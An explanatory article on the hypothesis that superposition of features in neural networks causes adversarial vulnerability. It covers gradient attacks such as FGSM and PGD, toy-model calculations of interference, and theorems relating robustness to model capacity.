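# Superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability

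## Adversarial examples, superposed features and the claim that connects them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. Almost every kind of neural network is vulnerable to such attacks. Superposition is an idea from a different field, the study of how networks store information internally. It means that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by letting the representations overlap. Since 2022, several research groups have argued that attackers exploit this overlap, and that superposition therefore explains part, perhaps most, of why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

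### Adversarial examples and how to make them

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a class they chose. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their illustration "ostrich". The changes were hardly visible, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

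Random noise does far less damage than perturbations chosen to fool a classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost illegible, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Chosen perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered this way also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data, which researchers call attack transfer.

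To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) defines x + δ as an adversarial example for a classifier f if δ stays within the budget and f(x + δ) differs from f(x), while a human would still give the input its original label. One budget in the paper's image experiments is 2/255 per pixel, or two steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image.

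Finding a good perturbation is easy for anyone who has the network's weights. During training, a procedure called backpropagation computes how the loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse) responds to each weight. The same procedure can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

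x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. Each pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step caused one of the paper's networks to misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α, and after each step returns to the nearest point inside the budget:

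xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for that return. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from many random points within the budget and found that the runs ended at similar values of the loss. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It means little unless the norm, budget and attack are also reported, because a weak attack also produces a high score.

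Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence: the network trains on inputs that an attacker has perturbed against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM-perturbed digits equal weight in the loss, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general form as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

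The inner part is the attack, which they approximated with PGD, and the outer part is ordinary training against it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack.

One influential account traces adversarial examples to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label well on clean data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. "Feature" here means a pattern in the data, whereas in the literature on superposition it means something inside the network.

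### Features, superposition and interference

The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, one for each unit, and so they mark a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Szegedy and colleagues, in the same paper that named adversarial examples, found that random directions in this space were as meaningful as single units: the images that excited a random direction most had as much in common as the images that excited a unit. Later work took directions as the basic object. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. It might be a curve at some angle, a floppy ear or the fact that a text is in French. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present, the layer's activation vector is

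h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

That is an assumption about networks. Much evidence supports it, but there is no proof that it covers everything a network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard, 2022) considers three working definitions of a feature but does not firmly commit to any of them.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles, and their number grows exponentially with m. Superposition is the use of this room: the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The cost appears when a later layer reads a feature. Projecting h onto the unit-length direction vⱼ gives

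aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The first term is the strength of feature j, the desired value. The sum is interference, a spurious signal that other active features add because their directions overlap with vⱼ. Sparsity keeps this interference small because most features are absent from most inputs, so most of the aᵢ are zero and the sum has few nonzero terms.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere. Under the survey's definition, superposition requires that the feature directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy.

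Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activation of the dictionary's entries, so that each input uses few of them.

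### The ReLU toy model

Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by inventing the data. The input x to their toy model is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then restore them:

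h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction that represents feature i. The second line reconstructs every feature using the transpose of W, adds a trainable offset b (the bias) and applies the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, weighted by the importance of each feature. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between features, so an experimenter can calculate the interference directly from the weights.

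Without the ReLU, superposition never helps, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The smallest case in which the ReLU changes this has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and with a bias of zero the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, the network restores it exactly and outputs zero for the other. The features cancel only when both are present. Two features stored in opposite directions are called an antipodal pair. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are present with probability p. The error is 2p² for the pair and p for a network that stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half.

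Elhage and colleagues found that when a network had two dimensions for five features, its arrangement of them depended on how sparse the data were. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature with value 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts about 0.81 from the reading of each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative contributions, and a slightly negative bias removes or reduces the positive ones.

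The usual measure of superposition in these models is features per dimension, the sum of all squared weights in W (its squared Frobenius norm) divided by m. A feature's column in W has length close to 1 if the model stores the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. A value above 1 means superposition, and a layer full of antipodal pairs has a value of 2.

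### The proposal of 2022

Elhage and colleagues studied why networks are hard to interpret, and gave adversarial examples one short section. They consider the row of WᵀW for the most important feature. Without superposition, the row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), and only the feature itself can change its output. With superposition, the row is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε now stands for a small overlap, so an attacker can change the output through inputs unrelated to the feature. More data may not fix this, because superposition can remain the best solution to the training task even with unlimited data. In their toy models, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced superposition in a brief trial.

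*Toy Models of Superposition* is "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition is responsible for adversarial examples in practice, and it points to compelling theories that explain them without it. It also describes what a "superposition maximalist stance" would predict. Making a network robust should reduce its performance, because the network has to give up features, and robust networks should be easier to interpret. Attacks should arguably transfer between networks, if correlations in the data lead different networks to arrange their features alike. Researchers had reported all of these effects before 2022, so the fit is encouraging but only a weak test.

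Others have since taken firmer positions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition may be a major contributor to adversarial examples, or even their primary cause. Bereska and colleagues say their measurements contradict the simple hypothesis. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but they don't rule out other causes.

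### Four claims

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the hypothesis contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Superposition is sufficient for vulnerability: overlap between features can by itself open a network to small attacks.
2. Superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples in real networks.
3. Reducing superposition at fixed capacity, in a network of the same size, raises robustness.
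4. Adversarial training reduces superposition.

Testing Claim 1 requires a setting where the experimenter knows the features, controls their overlap and can exclude other weaknesses. Toy models and theorems can supply that. Persuasive evidence would be quantitative. The experimenter would calculate from the overlaps which perturbation should work best, then check whether PGD, which does not use that calculation, finds the same one. A positive result would not show that superposition is necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layer in which to pack features, and its error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

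Claim 2 concerns how much of adversarial vulnerability superposition causes, and it is much harder to test. Superposition could cause little of the vulnerability even though it is certainly common. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. The direct test would remove the overlap between features from an ordinary trained network, change nothing else and measure how much the vulnerability falls. Gorton and Lewis concede that they have no method for doing this. The share may also vary between networks, since an attack exploits whichever weakness takes the smallest perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that superposition may be the main cause where capacity is tight and a secondary one elsewhere. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues considered the prevalence of the mechanism in general deep networks unresolved.

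Claim 3 matters most for building a defence, and the condition "at fixed capacity" is the difficult part. Widening a layer until every feature has its own dimension removes the overlap, but it also gives the network more capacity, so either change could explain a gain in robustness. If the width stays the same, n directions of unit length in m dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least n(n − m)/m. To go below that limit, the network has to drop features or store them more weakly, which may reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. A fair test therefore keeps the network the same size, reports both clean and robust accuracy, and uses strong attacks.

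Claim 4 reverses the causal direction, from robustness to superposition. An obvious test is to train two copies of one architecture, one of them adversarially, and compare their superposition. In a toy model, superposition can be measured directly from the weight matrix W. In image networks, researchers have to rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the estimates disagree. Gorton and Lewis infer less superposition in robust networks from lower SAE reconstruction error, while Bereska and colleagues find that adversarial training can increase the number of features they count. Even a clear reduction would not settle the other claims. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Elimadi accepts that adversarial examples arise from superposition, but the same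 changes would occur if the network became robust simply by discarding brittle patterns, and superposition fell as a by-product.

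## How overlap between features turns small changes into errors

A layer that reads feature j gets the feature's own strength aⱼ plus the interference Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ) from the other features. An error occurs when the interference is large enough to make an absent feature appear present or a present one appear absent. Training fixes the overlaps vⱼ · vᵢ, so in a finished network the interference depends only on the strengths aᵢ. In ordinary data, few terms of the sum are nonzero and they mostly cancel, but an attacker looks for an input whose feature strengths make the terms add up to a large total.

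### Typical inputs and worst inputs

Suppose k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and feature directions are random. In m dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/√m, and the overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. When the active features interfere with the reading of another feature, their contributions therefore partly cancel and sum to about √(k/m). If the contributions all had the same sign, the sum would be about k/√m. Sparsity reduces the interference by keeping k small.

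Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this reasoning into a guarantee. Take n random directions and a set of k active features chosen without regard to them. In the absence of other noise, every reading lies within a tolerance τ of its true value, except with probability q, provided that

m ≥ (2k/τ²) · ln(2n/q)

If every active feature has strength 1, a tolerance of just under one half lets a threshold separate the readings of present features from those of absent ones. With 10,000 features, 20 of them active, and a failure rate of 1%, about 2,300 dimensions are enough.

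A network can use a negative bias as a threshold to filter out weak interference between overlapping features, but the bias also lowers the readings of features that are present. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learned slightly longer feature vectors to compensate.

The ReLU also affects which overlaps a network learns. Elhage and colleagues split the training loss of their toy model by the number of active features and found that inputs with one active feature dominate the loss when the data are very sparse. On those inputs the ReLU removes all negative interference, so training does little to discourage large negative overlaps, which an attacker can use.

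Vompa's guarantee assumes that feature strengths are independent of feature directions. An attacker who has the weights can violate that assumption. In the example with 10,000 features and 2,300 dimensions, the attacker could activate the 20 features that overlap most with one absent feature. This would raise the absent feature's reading to roughly 1.3, above the normal reading of a feature that is present.

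A guarantee that covers every choice of k active features needs a much wider layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if one fixed linear map has to read all the features, the width must grow essentially as the square of k. Doubling the number of active features doubles the width required in Vompa's typical case but roughly quadruples it in the worst case. Vompa notes that adding a ReLU after the linear map does not change this.

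Gorton and Lewis link the contrast to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. They say it guarantees recovery only with high probability under random conditions, and not under adversarial ones. This understates what the theory guarantees. The classical theorem, as Shi and colleagues present it, covers every input with at most k active features, including inputs an attacker has chosen, and the width it needs grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. But its decoder solves an optimisation problem for each input to find a sparse explanation of the activations. Networks commonly read out features by taking dot products and applying a threshold, without this search, so Gorton and Lewis's claim is closer to the truth for those readouts.

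Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training reduces the average interference between features over the data, while adversarial training reduces the largest interference an attacker can produce. They offer this as intuition, not a derivation.

### Five features in two dimensions

Switching on 20 features is a large change to an input. Adversarial examples need a small one, and the natural way to keep the total change small is to change many features slightly. Gorton and Lewis write that the combined effect on the target can become arbitrarily large, subject to the limit on the total change. The toy model makes it possible to calculate the largest effect within that limit.

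Without its ReLU and bias, the toy model outputs WᵀWx. A perturbation δ to the input x changes the output for feature j by the dot product of δ and row j of WᵀW. That row contains feature j's overlap with every feature, including itself. For a perturbation of length ε, the dot product is largest when δ points along the row, so the largest change is ε times the length of the row. Elhage and colleagues used the same formula to construct their attacks.

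In a regular pentagon, five unit vectors stand 72 degrees apart. Row 1 of WᵀW is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

and the sum of its squares is 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5. An attacker can move the reading by √2.5, or about 1.58, times ε. If the five features had five dimensions, the row would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the limit would be ε. With a budget of 0.1, the best perturbation raises feature 1 by 0.063 and its two neighbours by 0.020 each, and lowers the other two by 0.051 each. The reading of feature 1 rises by 0.158.

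Of that rise, 0.063 is correct, because feature 1 really did increase by that amount. The remaining 0.095 is error. An attacker who wants only to maximize the error leaves feature 1 unchanged and uses the whole budget on the other four features, which moves the reading by √1.5, or about 1.22, times ε. With perpendicular features, the same attack would not change the reading, so the baseline for the pentagon is zero instead of one. The two negative overlaps produce 87% of the squared error, though they cause no error on inputs with one active feature.

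The result extends to any number of features. The squared length of row j is vⱼᵀ(WWᵀ)vⱼ. Suppose n unit vectors are evenly spread in m dimensions, so that every direction gets the same share of their total squared length. Then WWᵀ is n/m times the identity matrix, every row has a squared length of n/m, and an attacker can move any one reading by up to √(n/m) times ε. For unit vectors, n/m is the number of features per dimension, the usual measure of superposition, so the squared change grows in proportion to that measure. The part due to interference alone is √(n/m − 1) times ε.

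Elhage and colleagues found several such arrangements in their trained toy models. They also reported the share of a dimension that each feature gets. For unit vectors, the squared gain is 1 divided by that share.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Largest change in one reading, per unit of ε | Part from interference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension each | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron (4 in 3) | 1.33 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
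| Triangle (3 in 2) | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
| Antipodal pair (2 in 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Pentagon (5 in 2) | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| Square antiprism (8 in 3) | 2.67 | 1.63 | 1.29 |

Spacing the features unevenly does not lower the total squared gain, because the lower bound on squared overlap implies that the average over all features is at least n/m for any arrangement of unit vectors. Giving one feature a dimension to itself crowds the others and makes them easier to attack. Scaling down the readout does not help either. For evenly spread features, Shi and colleagues show that the best separate linear readout reduces the average error by a factor of n/m, but it does so by shrinking every reading, which shrinks the genuine signal as much as the attacker's contribution.

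A random perturbation of length ε moves a reading by about ε/√m, regardless of how many features share the m dimensions. Adding features therefore doesn't make a network more vulnerable to random noise, even though it strengthens the best attack.

The gain is still modest at plausible densities. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model, reads more than 128,000 vocabulary entries from 4,096 dimensions. If those entries had evenly spread unit vectors, the gain would be about 5.6. A gain of 10 would require 100 features per dimension. Overlap at a single linear readout therefore makes a network easier to attack, but something else must contribute for a change of one or two steps in pixel value to reverse a confident prediction.

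### What the ReLU and the bias change

The ReLU and the bias protect absent features much better than present ones. If feature 1 of the pentagon has strength 1, the others are zero and the bias is −0.31, the readings before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature 1 is 0.69 and the others are zero. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the output for feature 1 by the full 0.158, because the ReLU is linear for positive inputs. The attack cannot activate the two features with negative readings, because it would have to raise a reading by more than 1.12. The two neighbours are exactly at the threshold, so any increase in their readings changes the output.

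On an empty input, every reading is 0.31 below the threshold, so an attacker needs a budget of about 0.20 to switch on any feature. A more negative bias raises this minimum but also weakens every genuine reading, so a network that relies on the bias for robustness performs worse on clean data.

Feature strengths in the toy data cannot fall below zero, so an attacker cannot lower a feature that is already absent. On an empty input, this reduces the largest possible rise in the reading of feature 1 from 1.58ε to 1.09ε. If feature 1 is the only one present, an attacker can still lower its reading by 1.52ε by lowering feature 1 itself and raising the two features on the far side of the pentagon. In this model, it is therefore easier to hide a feature than to make an absent one appear present.

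The ReLU can also make a network look safer than it is. Elhage and colleagues found that the outputs of very sparse models were zero 99% of the time. A ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient, so attacks by gradient descent worked poorly even where a successful perturbation existed. To avoid this effect, called gradient masking, the group calculated its attacks directly from WᵀW.

### From readings to class predictions

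A classifier compares readings, so an attacker has to change the difference between two of them. Stevinson and colleagues analyse a network in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A matrix W_e compresses the input to h = W_e x, and the score of class c is the dot product of h with a class vector w_c. Their Proposition 1 says that the best L2 perturbation for raising the score of a target class t relative to the source class s is

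δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The proof uses the same argument as the one above for a single reading. The perturbation changes the difference between the scores by δ · W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), which is largest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). That perturbation changes an input with encoder direction vᵢ in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), so it also changes the evidence for a third class whenever that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s.

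The pentagon shows how this produces an adversarial example in the strict sense. Let its five directions stand for five classes, used both to encode and to read, and let the input be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). To bring class 2 level with class 1, the formula gives the perturbed input

(0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22)

The perturbation has a length of 0.37, and any slightly larger step makes the network predict class 2. The correct answer is still class 1, which has by far the most evidence. If evidence cannot be negative, the attack still succeeds but requires a length of 0.47. With five perpendicular directions, a perturbation would need a length of 0.71 to make the two classes' scores equal, and the evidence for them would then be equal too. Such a network scores each class by its evidence, so no perturbation can change the prediction without changing the correct answer.

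Stevinson and colleagues build this condition into their synthetic experiments by recomputing the correct class after each perturbation and counting an attack as successful only if that class is unchanged. Nobody can do this calculation for photographs, so researchers assume that a human would give the same label to any version of a photograph within a small perturbation budget. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of a perturbation is interference and how much is a slight, real change in the evidence.

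### Why the arrangement matters

Networks with equal amounts of superposition can need different attacks. Stevinson and colleagues compare two models with three classes in two dimensions. In both, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1). Model A has v₃ = (1, 1)/√2, while Model B has v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, Proposition 1 gives these perturbations, up to scale:

Model A: (−1, 1, 0)

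Model B: (−1, 1, −√2)

The evidence for class 3 does not change in Model A, but in Model B it changes more than the evidence for either of the classes involved. The two models have the same rank, use the same plane and store 1.5 features per dimension. Stevinson and colleagues use them to argue that low rank, which other researchers had already linked to vulnerability, does not determine the attack.

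The models also show that features per dimension is an imperfect measure of risk. A perturbation of length ε can shift the difference between classes 1 and 2 by 1.41ε in Model A and by 2ε in Model B. Both models have the same squared overlaps and the same largest change in each single reading. They differ only in the sign of one overlap, which a measure that squares the overlaps or counts features doesn't capture.

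Proposition 2 concerns attack transfer. If a rotation or reflection turns the encoder directions and class vectors of one model into those of another, the two models have the same best perturbations. This is because the formula in Proposition 1 contains only dot products, which either one leaves unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred far more often between toy models with similar arrangements.

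Arranging features in the same shape does not guarantee that an attack will transfer between networks, because each feature must also have the same neighbours. Suppose that a second pentagon places the features in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The perturbation that raised the reading of feature 1 by 0.158 in the first pentagon now raises two features that interfere negatively with feature 1 and lowers two that interfere positively. These four contributions exactly cancel the increase in feature 1, so its reading does not change. Proposition 2 gives only a sufficient condition, and attacks may transfer between networks for other reasons.

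### What Proposition 1 cannot show

Proposition 1 does not depend on superposition. Its proof holds for every linear classifier, including one with more dimensions than features and one with no hidden layer. When features are perpendicular, the perturbation it gives lowers the evidence for one class and raises the evidence for the other. Stevinson and colleagues found that PGD perturbations closely matched the formula. But in a linear network, the gradient of the difference between two scores is the same everywhere, so a working gradient attack should find that direction whether or not features overlap. Both the proposition and the PGD result also fit the older explanation that linearity itself makes networks vulnerable.

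Evidence for superposition has to come from the content of the perturbation. If features overlap, the perturbation should change the network's evidence for unrelated classes, by amounts that follow from the dot products, while the correct answer stays the same. A wide network that has learned its task imperfectly may also show this pattern because it responds to irrelevant inputs, but better training could remove those responses. When n features share m dimensions and m is less than n, no linear readout can remove all such responses, because its matrix of responses has rank at most m. Shi and colleagues show that the squared distance between this matrix and a perfect readout is at least n − m.

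### Several layers

Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can use interference to create unwanted activations in one layer, which become input to the next, and that the errors grow as they pass through the network. If every layer multiplied the error by 1.58, three layers would multiply it by almost 4. This repeated growth could provide the amplification that a single readout lacks, but Gorton and Lewis do not prove that it happens.

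The product of the layers' gains is only an upper limit on how much an error can grow. To reach it, the error leaving each layer would have to point in the direction the next layer amplifies most, but an attacker can choose only the perturbation at the input. Biases and ReLUs may also reduce a small error to zero before it can grow.

Errors do not necessarily compound from one layer to the next. If a second linear layer stores the same features in the same evenly spread arrangement, it multiplies both the signal and the error in every reading from the first layer by n/m, so the error stays the same size relative to the signal. Errors can compound only if the layers arrange the features differently or compute something new from them, and the outcome then depends on how the arrangements fit together.

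An attacker can change each feature directly in a toy model, where the input is the list of features, but can change only pixels in an image network. The network's first layers then determine which combinations of features a small change can produce. Stevinson and colleagues expect that successful attacks produce combinations that natural images never contain. The formula √(n/m) describes how much damage such a combination can do once it reaches a readout, but not how many pixels have to change to produce it.

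## Theorems on how much capacity robustness needs

In the toy model, an attacker can do less damage when fewer features share each dimension. Other theoretical work reaches a similar-sounding conclusion, that robust networks have to be large. Its theorems relate to the number of parameters, training examples and input dimensions, not to features or their overlap, so they support the superposition hypothesis only if larger networks also have fewer features sharing each dimension.

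### The universal law of robustness

Several of these theorems measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is its steepest slope. It is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose a classifier aims for a score of +1 on one class and −1 on the other, and predicts by the sign. An attacker who wants to reverse a score of 1 then needs an L2 perturbation of length at least 1/L, so a small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness.

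Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, fitted to N random points on a sphere in d dimensions with random labels of +1 or −1. They conjectured that any such network that fits every label has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(N/m). About N/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, but the conjecture implies that a network this small has a slope of order √d somewhere. To keep the slope from growing with d, the network would need about N neurons, or one for each training point. They proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when N is about as large as d.

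A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and most other models with adjustable parameters. If a model with p parameters fits N noisy examples in d dimensions, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ C · √(Nd/p)

where C collects constants, logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the noise. Fitting N examples takes roughly N parameters, while fitting them smoothly takes roughly Nd.

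The theorem needs three assumptions. The labels must contain some randomness that the input cannot predict, and the model's training error must be below the level of that noise, which means that the model has memorised part of it. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs:

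P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²)

Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution.

The proof starts with a single function of Lipschitz constant L, fixed before the data is drawn, and labels that are random signs. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be close to +1 and close to −1 on sizeable shares of inputs, and it takes the rarer value on a share of at most about exp(−d/L²). To fit the data, it has to take that value at about half of the N points, which has probability at most about exp(−Nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) functions that are distinct at the precision that matters, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − Nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least Nd/L², and rearranging this condition gives the law.

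The bound cannot be made much stronger. Bubeck and Sellke build a smooth function that fits the data by placing a small bump of the right sign at each of the N training points. Each bump needs d numbers for its position and one for its label, so N(d + 1) parameters are enough.

The conditions on noise and parameter size both matter. The law does not apply to a network that stops training when its error reaches the noise level. It can also fail for a network with enormous weights, because a single number of unlimited precision can encode a large family of functions. Bubeck and Sellke use this fact to construct a three-layer network that violates the law. The same method appears to fail with only two layers, at least for ReLU networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, gives a proof of the 2020 conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear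 activations, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU puts a crease in the function along a hyperplane, and creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with no steep slope therefore cannot have a sharp crease, whatever the size of the original weights. The condition on the inputs is easier to relax, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extend the law to other kinds of data.

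A large Lipschitz constant shows only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from any input that occurs in practice, so it is weaker evidence of vulnerability than a small constant is of safety. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data even if its squared gradient is exponentially small on average. So the law rules out a worst-case guarantee for small models, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can fool them on a typical photograph.

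### The law applied to MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Images of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the relevant d is probably much smaller than 784. Bubeck and Sellke consider values between 15 and 150. With C set to 1, the law gives these lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant:

| Parameters | d = 784 | d = 150 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
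| 60,000 | 28 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 million | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 47 million | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A smooth fit becomes possible when the bound falls to about 1. That takes 47 million parameters if d is the number of pixels, 9 million if d is 150, and 900,000 if d is 15.

Mądry and colleagues had already measured how size affects robustness on MNIST by adversarially training networks of increasing capacity. As Bubeck and Sellke read the published plot, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, chance level for ten digits, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The predicted range of roughly one to ten million parameters overlaps with these figures and is much closer to them than the old rule of one parameter per training example.

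The agreement is only loose. The prediction varies by a factor of ten depending on the choice of d, and C is unknown. MNIST also has little random label noise, so Bubeck and Sellke substitute the few per cent of digits that good models get wrong. The experiment measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity attacks, whereas the theorem concerns training error and slopes in the L2 norm. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative". For ImageNet, which they count as about 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion.

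### Brittle shortcuts

The universal law is about models that memorise noise in the labels. Other theorems show that robustness can require a larger model even when the labels are clean, because the simplest way to classify the data is not robust.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, observes that people classify images robustly, so robust classifiers exist. He hypothesizes that they must be more complex than the ones researchers train. In his first example, each of n input numbers equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier can predict the label from the sign of the numbers' sum. With 10,000 numbers, the sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier errs about 2% of the time. An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 can move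 the sum by 5,000, enough to reverse practically any prediction.

Rounding each number to the nearest of +1 and −1 before adding would undo the attack completely, but a linear classifier cannot round. It can become more robust only by using fewer inputs. A linear classifier that uses a single number withstands this attack but is wrong 49% of the time. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a substantial error rate under attack on these data, and that those that add up a chosen subset of the inputs face a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off comes from the limits of the classifier, since the classifier that rounds first is both accurate and robust.

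Nakkiran's second example requires far more than rounding. The input consists of a string z of zeros and ones and one extra number, which is ε if the label is 1 and zero if it is 0. A classifier can always get the label right from the extra number, but an attacker who can change the input by up to ε can remove that information. A robust classifier therefore has to work out the label from z, and Nakkiran chooses a rule for which no algorithm does noticeably better than guessing in less than exponential time. He concedes that such a rule is unlikely to occur in nature.

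*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower bound on the size of robust networks. The data points lie on a grid with K positions along each of d − 1 axes. The last coordinate is slightly above one half for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes using that coordinate alone. Points with different labels are always at least one grid step apart, so a robust classifier also exists. But an attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly one half, so a robust network has to recover the label from the grid position, and the labels of the K^(d−1) positions can follow any pattern. The number of parameters limits how many labellings a family of ReLU networks can produce, so for some patterns the network must be exponentially large in d, even if it may misclassify a small constant share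 of the points.

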